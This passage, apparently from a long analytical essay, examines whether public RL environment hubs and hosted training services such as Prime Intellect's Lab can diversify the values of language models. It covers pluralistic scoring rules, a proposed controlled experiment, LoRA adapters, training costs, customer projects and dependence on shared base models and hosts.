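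What a model considers important reveals more about its values than which tree it chooses. In *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers*, Nakayashiki and Watanabe (2026) asked 18 models to select important sentences from 120 web documents and compared the selections with highlights that readers had made for their own purposes. The typical agreement score was 0.093 between two models and 0.040 between two readers. Newer models agreed more, with a score of 0.178 for a pair from 2026 compared with 0.056 for a pair from 2024. If this trend continues, using judge models from several companies will add less variety than the number of companies suggests.

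### Turning people's judgements into an environment

Some projects collect judgements about values directly from people. They could give an environment's author better material than a judge model's own taste.

| Project | What people provide | What an environment's author would still have to decide |
|---|---|---|
| PRISM | Questions about values and feedback on models' replies | Whose feedback counts, and how to combine it |
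| Community Alignment | Choices between alternative replies | How to turn the choices into a score |
| Infinity-Chat, from the Hivemind study | Ratings and preferences from 25 people for each example | Whether to reward the average opinion or a range of opinions |
| Collective Constitutional AI | Principles for a model to follow | How a judge should apply each principle |

PRISM has the broadest reach of the datasets whose figures are given here, with about 8,100 prompts from people in 75 countries. But many of its prompts ask for facts, so Bhatia and colleagues had to filter and rewrite them to get their 550 contested questions. Infinity-Chat is better for studying disagreement because 25 people judged each example. Collective Constitutional AI gives people influence over general rules, but a principle such as "be fair" leaves more to the judge than a rating of a particular reply does. The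 PERSONA dataset is cheaper, but its 1,500 users are simulated, and a language model decides what they think.

One small precedent for this kind of training is *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026), which describes using reinforcement learning to teach a single small model to present several perspectives in one reply.

Consider how an author might build an environment about school phone bans. The prompts would be questions from parents, teachers and pupils, with a quarter of them set aside for testing. The author would recruit people from each group to rate sample replies, and keep the groups' ratings separate. The scoring rule would then depend on the sense of pluralism the author wanted:

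- **Overton:** the raters agree on a list of reasonable positions, and a reply earns the fraction it explains accurately. A reply that covers three of five positions scores 0.6.
- **Steerable:** the prompt names a group, and the reply's score is the rating that group would give it.
- **Distributional:** the score depends on a whole group of attempts, since one reply can't match a population's division of opinion.

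Simply summing opposed rewards trains a model towards giving the majority's answer every time, so the distributional rule needs a different calculation. Suppose 60% of the population supports a ban. If a share *q* of the model's attempts support it, the scorer could give each of those attempts 0.6 − *q* and each opposing attempt *q* − 0.6. If 12 of 16 attempts support the ban, *q* is 0.75, so supporting attempts score −0.15 and opposing attempts score 0.15. After subtracting the group's average score, the advantages are −0.075 and 0.225, and training makes opposition more common. When 60% of attempts support the ban, every score is zero and training stops changing the balance. An ordinary reward function couldn't apply this rule because it scores one attempt at a time, and *q* depends on the whole group.

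People can't rate every attempt during training, so the author would need a judge model that predicts their ratings. Jiang and colleagues found that judge models match human ratings less well on replies that people disagree about, which are the ones this environment needs them to rate. The author should therefore check the judge's accuracy separately for each group. If it predicted parents' ratings well and teachers' badly, training would represent parents much better than teachers, even if both groups' ratings had equal weight.

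The final test should use the questions set aside earlier, new raters from the same groups and, ideally, a different judge. Some test questions should look nothing like the environment's prompts. Otherwise the author might find only that the model had learned to score well with one judge in one format.

### The missing experiment

None of these studies varies how many environments a model trains on, or who wrote them, and keeps everything else the same. Jagadeesh and colleagues changed the reward on identical prompts, but one company set both rewards. Karouzos and colleagues compared models trained in different reward domains, but measured variety rather than positions. Clay and colleagues compared 10,000 mixed prompts with 100 mathematics prompts, but used random rewards and did not measure values.

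A direct experiment would separate the number of authors from the number of standards they apply. Each condition would use 20 environments and the same starting model, prompts and amount of training. The environments would make up 5% of the training mix, as in OpenAI's experiment, and only their rubrics would differ.

| Condition | Who writes the rubrics | What the rubrics reward |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Nobody; the 5% is ordinary tasks | Correct answers |
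| One author, one standard | One person | That person's standard |
| Many authors, one standard | 20 people with a shared guide | The same standard as above |
| One author, many standards | One person, working from interviews with 20 groups | Each group's standard |
| Many authors, many standards | One member of each group | Their own group's standard |

The researchers would test each model before and after training, using contested questions, surveys, dilemmas, open-ended questions asked repeatedly, and scenarios about reporting wrongdoing. They should publish the tests and the planned analysis in advance so they can't pick the most flattering measure later. They should also repeat the experiment on a second starting model trained on different supervised examples, because those examples may determine how much the rewards can change the model.

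Each condition would need several runs, since two runs with identical settings can still differ. Suppose repeated runs vary by a standard deviation of 0.03 in the probability of taking a given position, and the researchers want to detect a difference of 0.05. With the usual 5% threshold for significance and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, they need about

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.03² / 0.05² ≈ 5.6

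runs per condition. Rounding up to six gives 30 runs for each starting model. A small open model would make this affordable, though a larger one might respond differently.

If having many authors matters in itself, the two conditions with one standard should produce different models. If those two conditions produce the same model, but models from the conditions with many standards differ from it, the rubrics' standards matter more than the number of people who write them. Comparing the one author with the 20 group members would also show whether an outsider can represent a group's standard as well as someone who holds it.

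The researchers could test the coordinator's influence by giving the 20 group members' environments to several independent teams and letting each team choose the shares, the judge and the filters. They could then keep one team's settings fixed and use environments written by 20 other members of the same groups. If the models' values varied more between teams than between sets of authors, the coordinator would have more influence than the authors on what the model valued.

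## Can people use the hub to train their own models instead?

People who dislike a coordinator's choices can take an environment from the hub, change its rubric and train their own model. A small run has cost less than $5. But the customer projects that Prime Intellect describes mostly aim for accuracy on narrow tasks, and the company has withdrawn its cheapest way of training and running a separate model.

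### The case for separate models

When the two authors in the loan example share one training run, the one whose environment makes up less of the training mix can end up with no influence. If they train separate models, each model's mix consists entirely of its author's environment, and people who want advice can pick the model whose standard they prefer.

People can use the hub to train their own models, and no coordinator can prevent it. Suppose a group of school counsellors finds a public environment that gives a weight of 1 to a clear recommendation and 0.2 to setting out both sides. If its licence allows, they can copy the code, swap those weights, choose their own judge model and start from any model with published parameters. They would then be the coordinator of their own run, and could train towards a standard that a large developer would never adopt because too few of its customers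 share it.

Will Brown of Prime Intellect makes a commercial version of this argument in *Building the GitHub for RL Environments*, a Sequoia Capital podcast interview. He predicts that most AI companies will want their own research lab. He argues that a company's accumulated expertise is hard to fit into a prompt but can build up in a model's weights.

The argument is weakened by the fact that a separate model affects only the people who use it. A student who asks a popular chatbot about a loan gets an answer based on that chatbot's standards, however many alternatives exist. How much separate models matter therefore depends on what they cost to train and run, and on what their owners choose to reward.

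### Adapters and hosted training

A language model stores what it has learned in large grids of numbers called weight matrices. Full training can change every number in them. A cheaper method, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, leaves the original numbers fixed and trains a small set of added weights, called an adapter. If *W* is one of the original matrices, the adapted model uses

*W* + (*α* / *r*) × *B* × *A*

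Here *B* is a tall, narrow matrix with *r* columns, *A* is a short, wide one with *r* rows, and *α* sets the adapter's strength. A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns contains about 16.8 million numbers. If *r* is 16, *B* and *A* together contain about 131,000, less than 1% as many. Training usually starts with *B* at zero, so at first the adapted model behaves exactly like the original.

Many adapters can share one copy of the base model, and Prime Intellect built its first hosted training service around this. The company's *What is Lab?* describes three components. An orchestrator took tasks from the customer's environment and requested attempts, an inference system ran the model to produce them, and a trainer used the scores to update the adapter. The inference system then loaded the updated adapter for the next attempts. Each customer had its own orchestrator but shared the inference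 system and trainer with other customers, so the company could charge per token instead of for whole machines.

At the end of a run, the customer had an adapter. Prime Intellect's *Deploying LoRA Adapters for Inference* shows how to put it online with one command and use it in an application by giving the base model's name followed by the adapter's identifier.

Prime Intellect has since retired this shared service. For hosted training, it now gives each run its own GPUs (the chips that do most of the computing), trains all of the model's weights and charges by the GPU-hour. Customers can still download their old adapters, but Prime Intellect no longer runs them on its inference service. The company's open-source trainer still supports LoRA for people who have their own GPUs or rent a dedicated cluster.

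### A small run on two GPUs

The September 2025 walkthrough on Hugging Face documents one small run from start to finish. The run was meant to improve Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 0.6 billion parameters, at the hub's name-sorting task. The much stronger GPT-4.1-mini already scored 0.982 on that task, while Qwen3-0.6B averaged 0.403.

The author rented two NVIDIA A6000 GPUs from Prime Intellect, one to produce the model's attempts and the other to update its weights. The model was small enough to train in full, so the author didn't use an adapter. Each step used 64 attempts, eight at each of eight tasks, and the author set a limit of 1,000 steps. Training took about eight hours.

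On a repeat of the original test, the average score rose from 0.403 to 0.578. The test had only five tasks, with three attempts at each, and the scores varied widely. If the five tasks were the same both times, almost two-thirds of the improvement came from one task, where the average rose from 0.185 to 0.75. On another, it fell from 0.39 to 0.29. The author noticed that the difference could be chance and ran a larger test, which confirmed that the trained model was better and produced more perfect lists.

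The run shows that one person can train on a hub environment without a research team, though it took some specialist knowledge. The author had to use a modified copy of Qwen3-0.6B because the standard version deletes its earlier reasoning from a conversation, which interferes with this kind of multi-turn training. The author also kept the environment's original reward, so the run is not an example of someone training towards a different standard. Changing the standard could have been as simple as editing the exponent the environment applies to each similarity score.

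Prime Intellect's page for its open-source trainer, *PRIME-RL*, has a newer example that uses an adapter. The company estimates that a 4-billion-parameter model can learn the sorting task in just over an hour on one H100 GPU.

NVIDIA published a tutorial that uses Lab, Prime Intellect's training platform, to train an adapter for Nemotron 3 Nano, a 30-billion-parameter model, for less than $5. After 100 training steps, the model solved 29 of 32 mathematics problems, up from seven. The gain is too large to be chance, but some of it probably didn't come from better mathematics. In the failure NVIDIA shows, the model used up its five turns calling tools that didn't exist and never answered. After training, it solved the same equation with one valid call. The tutorial relies on the shared service, so nobody can now repeat it as written.

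### The price of a larger run

Prime Intellect's *Models & Pricing* used to list a price per million tokens for each model, but the current version lists no dollar rates. Customers see the hourly price of each type of GPU in the company's command-line tool. Prime Intellect advises them to test an environment on a small model before paying for a large one.

Another provider's prices give a rough idea of the cost. Lambda's *AI cloud pricing* lists NVIDIA B200 GPUs in clusters at these rates:

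| Size of cluster | Price per GPU-hour | Two weeks' rental, before tax |
|---|---|---|
| 16 GPUs | $9.86 | About $53,000 |
| 64 GPUs | $9.36 | About $201,000 |
| 256 GPUs | $8.87 | About $763,000 |

Two weeks is the shortest rental at these prices. Prime Intellect and NVIDIA trained a Nemotron model on 2,500 office tasks in about 11 hours on 128 GB200 GPUs, or 1,408 GPU-hours. Billed by the hour at $9.36 per GPU, that run would cost about $13,000, although the GB200 is a different product and may be priced differently. Renting 128 GPUs for the full two weeks at the same rate would cost about $400,000.

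These figures cover one successful run. A team usually needs several attempts to find a reward function that works, and it also has to pay for judge models, sandboxes and the staff who read the results.

### Who uses Lab, and for what?

Prime Intellect opened Lab in beta in February 2026 and to everyone on 7 May. The company's *Releasing Lab* (2026) reports that hundreds of users completed more than 10,000 training runs during the beta. At the full launch, customers could choose from 14 models made by NVIDIA, OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba's Qwen team, with 1 to 70 billion parameters.

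Ten thousand runs produced fewer than ten thousand models in use. If there were 500 users, each made 20 runs on average, and many of those would have been tests, failures or repeats. Some users were not trying to produce a model. Brown told Sequoia Capital that companies that sell environments use training runs to look for bugs and loopholes before a large lab trains on their work.

In July 2026, Prime Intellect raised $130 million in a round led by Radical Ventures, with NVIDIA, Intel and Dell's investment arms among the other backers. The company claims more than 6,000 customers and over $100 million in annualised revenue in its announcement, reproduced in Intel Capital's *Prime Intellect Raises $130M Series A to Build the Open Superintelligence Stack*. Press reports such as SVDaily's repeat the company's figures. The analyst firm Sacra gives a valuation of $1 billion in its profile of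 the company.

The customer and revenue figures are a poor measure of how many people train their own models, because they also cover GPU rental, inference and sandboxes. If each of the 10,000 beta runs had cost $5, as NVIDIA's did, together they would have brought in $50,000, or 0.05% of $100 million.

The company lists the subjects of the beta runs as mathematics, code, web browsing, games, customer support, long tasks and business workflows, but gives no count for any of them. The customer projects provide more detail:

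| Customer | What it built or trained | Published result |
|---|---|---|
| Ramp, a financial software company | FastAsk, a 35-billion-parameter model that finds answers in spreadsheets | 4% more accurate and 27% faster than Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Zapier | A benchmark and 600 training tasks about office automation | No result for a trained model |
| NVIDIA | A Nemotron model trained on long office workflows | Score on an automation benchmark rose from 34.0% to 57.7% |

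Prime Intellect selected these examples, and the customers are not independent of the company. Investors in its funding round included NVIDIA, a co-founder of Zapier, and Ramp's co-chief executive, who praises the platform in the funding announcement. The scores could still be accurate, but they are weak evidence of what a typical user gets.

None of the three projects, as the company describes them, set out to change a contested disposition. Ramp wanted correct answers quickly and cheaply. People are unlikely to ask a spreadsheet-searching model for personal advice, such as whether to lend money to a relative, so a thousand models like FastAsk would add almost nothing to the range of advice people receive. Character.AI has more reason to train distinctive personalities, because its users talk to fictional characters. Prime Intellect names Character.AI as a customer but doesn't specify what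 it buys, and Character.AI may only be renting GPUs.

Some users described in the interview with Sequoia Capital have other aims. Graduate students use the hub to learn, often by training models on games such as Wordle. Medical AI groups, including Sophont and OpenMed, build their own tests and environments because they need to earn doctors' trust. A medical group might well want to decide for itself when a model should admit uncertainty or send a patient to a doctor, and could then run the trained model inside a hospital. This is probably the best example of the strong case, though neither group's reward functions appear in the interview.

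### Shared base models

Models with different owners can still behave alike because they start from the same few base models. All five training examples on the page for Prime Intellect's trainer start from Qwen models, one of which DeepSeek had retrained. Intel Capital presents sharing a base model as an advantage of reinforcement learning, because one can power many applications.

Suppose 1,000 owners each train a model for accuracy on their own company's documents. Of these owners, 60% start from one base model, 20% from a second, 10% from a third and 5% from each of two more. When a user asks for personal advice, which none of the owners trained for, the answer will depend largely on the base model. Although there are 1,000 owners, the effective number of starting points is about 3.2. These may also resemble one another, because different developers' models are already similar.

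Full training doesn't remove this problem. It can change more of the model than an adapter can, but it still starts from the base model's weights, and a reward for finding the right spreadsheet cell doesn't directly train the model to give advice differently.

The inherited habits can still change. An adapter modifies the same matrices that the model uses for everything, and OpenAI's experiment with health conversations showed that rewards in one subject can alter behaviour in many others. A business that trains for narrow accuracy may therefore shift its model's disposition by accident. Prime Intellect's published customer results cover only accuracy, speed and cost, so they don't show whether this has happened. If many businesses shifted their models by accident, the models would become more varied, but not because anyone had decided how they should behave.

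An owner who wants a different standard has to reward it deliberately. This is possible with any of these base models, as long as the model shows the desired behaviour often enough to earn some reward. The counsellors could train their model on a few hundred questions about loans, phones and family arguments, and its advice would no longer depend mainly on Qwen's or NVIDIA's choices. Few people have both a contested standard to teach and a reason to pay for teaching it, and this is a bigger obstacle than the technology.

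### Private environments

Even when an owner writes an unusual rubric, other people may never see it. Brown told Sequoia Capital that many of the people his company works with keep their environments private and use the public ones for comparison, for instance to check whether a model trained on a private task has also improved on a similar public one.

Businesses have good reasons to keep their environments private. The environments may contain customer data, and Prime Intellect itself told companies in its funding announcement that training on their own products builds a "compounding moat" against competitors. A company that believes this would be foolish to publish its environment.

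A private environment can still make the models in use more varied, but others can't train on it or tell whether it rewards patient advice or sales. The hub's public collection benefits more from templates than from finished business environments. According to Brown, the template people most often copy and adapt is WikiSearch, in which a model answers questions by searching Wikipedia. Users can swap in their own documents and keep the rest. The copies mostly apply the same way of scoring searches to many subjects, so they add task diversity but little value diversity.

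### The host's terms and the cost of leaving

A customer who trains on hosted machines depends on the host instead of the coordinator of a large model. Prime Intellect's terms changed several times in 2026. When it opened the beta in February, it listed models from Arcee, Hugging Face, Allen AI and Z.ai, as well as its own INTELLECT-3. In May, it announced 14 launch models and named none of these among their suppliers. Full training was still in a closed beta in late October. Prime Intellect had to approve each team, and customers could use only models already stored on its machines.

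By late November, customers could start full training themselves, and on-demand runs could download unlisted models from Hugging Face. Reserved clusters can still use a model only if the company has stored it there or the customer has loaded it onto their own storage. Customers had no vote on these changes, including the closure of the service that had made a $5 run possible. Some of the changes gave customers more choice, and the company may have had sound technical reasons for all of them.

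Customers can leave Prime Intellect and train their models elsewhere. Anyone may use or modify its trainer under the Apache 2.0 licence, the `verifiers` library is also open-source, and the weights of the base models are public. When the company stopped running customers' adapters, it let them keep the files. OpenAI's customers have less protection. OpenAI's *Billing guide for the Reinforcement Fine Tuning API* lists a price of $100 per hour for training its o4-mini model with reinforcement learning, but customers can't take the weights elsewhere. According to Sacra, OpenAI is closing its self-serve training platform. Existing active customers can start new jobs until 6 January 2027, and their trained models will keep running only until OpenAI retires the base models.

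Leaving Prime Intellect takes some preparation. Its hosted training doesn't save the model by default, and Prime Intellect warns in its guide that a customer who forgets to set up storage will finish a run with a record of the rewards but no trained weights. Customers who save their weights have to convert them to a standard format before other software can load them. People with old adapters also need the exact base model the adapter was trained to modify, since the adapter is useless without it.

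The larger cost is running the model after training. With shared hosting, an owner could pay for a model only when somebody used it, but an owner who runs the model alone has to keep a GPU switched on. At Lambda's price for a small cluster, a single B200 would cost about $7,200 a month, however little it was used. A small model can run on a much cheaper chip, but a counselling service with 50 users would find even a modest monthly bill hard to justify. Such a group might do better with another shared host such as Fireworks AI, which lets customers run several adapters on one base model, although Fireworks can also change its terms.

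An owner who left Prime Intellect would still depend on NVIDIA. Prime Intellect's trainer requires at least one NVIDIA GPU, and NVIDIA supplies some of the base models. NVIDIA has also agreed to buy Hugging Face, from which many owners would download the other models. An owner could keep copies of the weights and rewrite the software for different chips, but that would take the resources of a well-funded company, which a few counsellors with a better rubric would not have.
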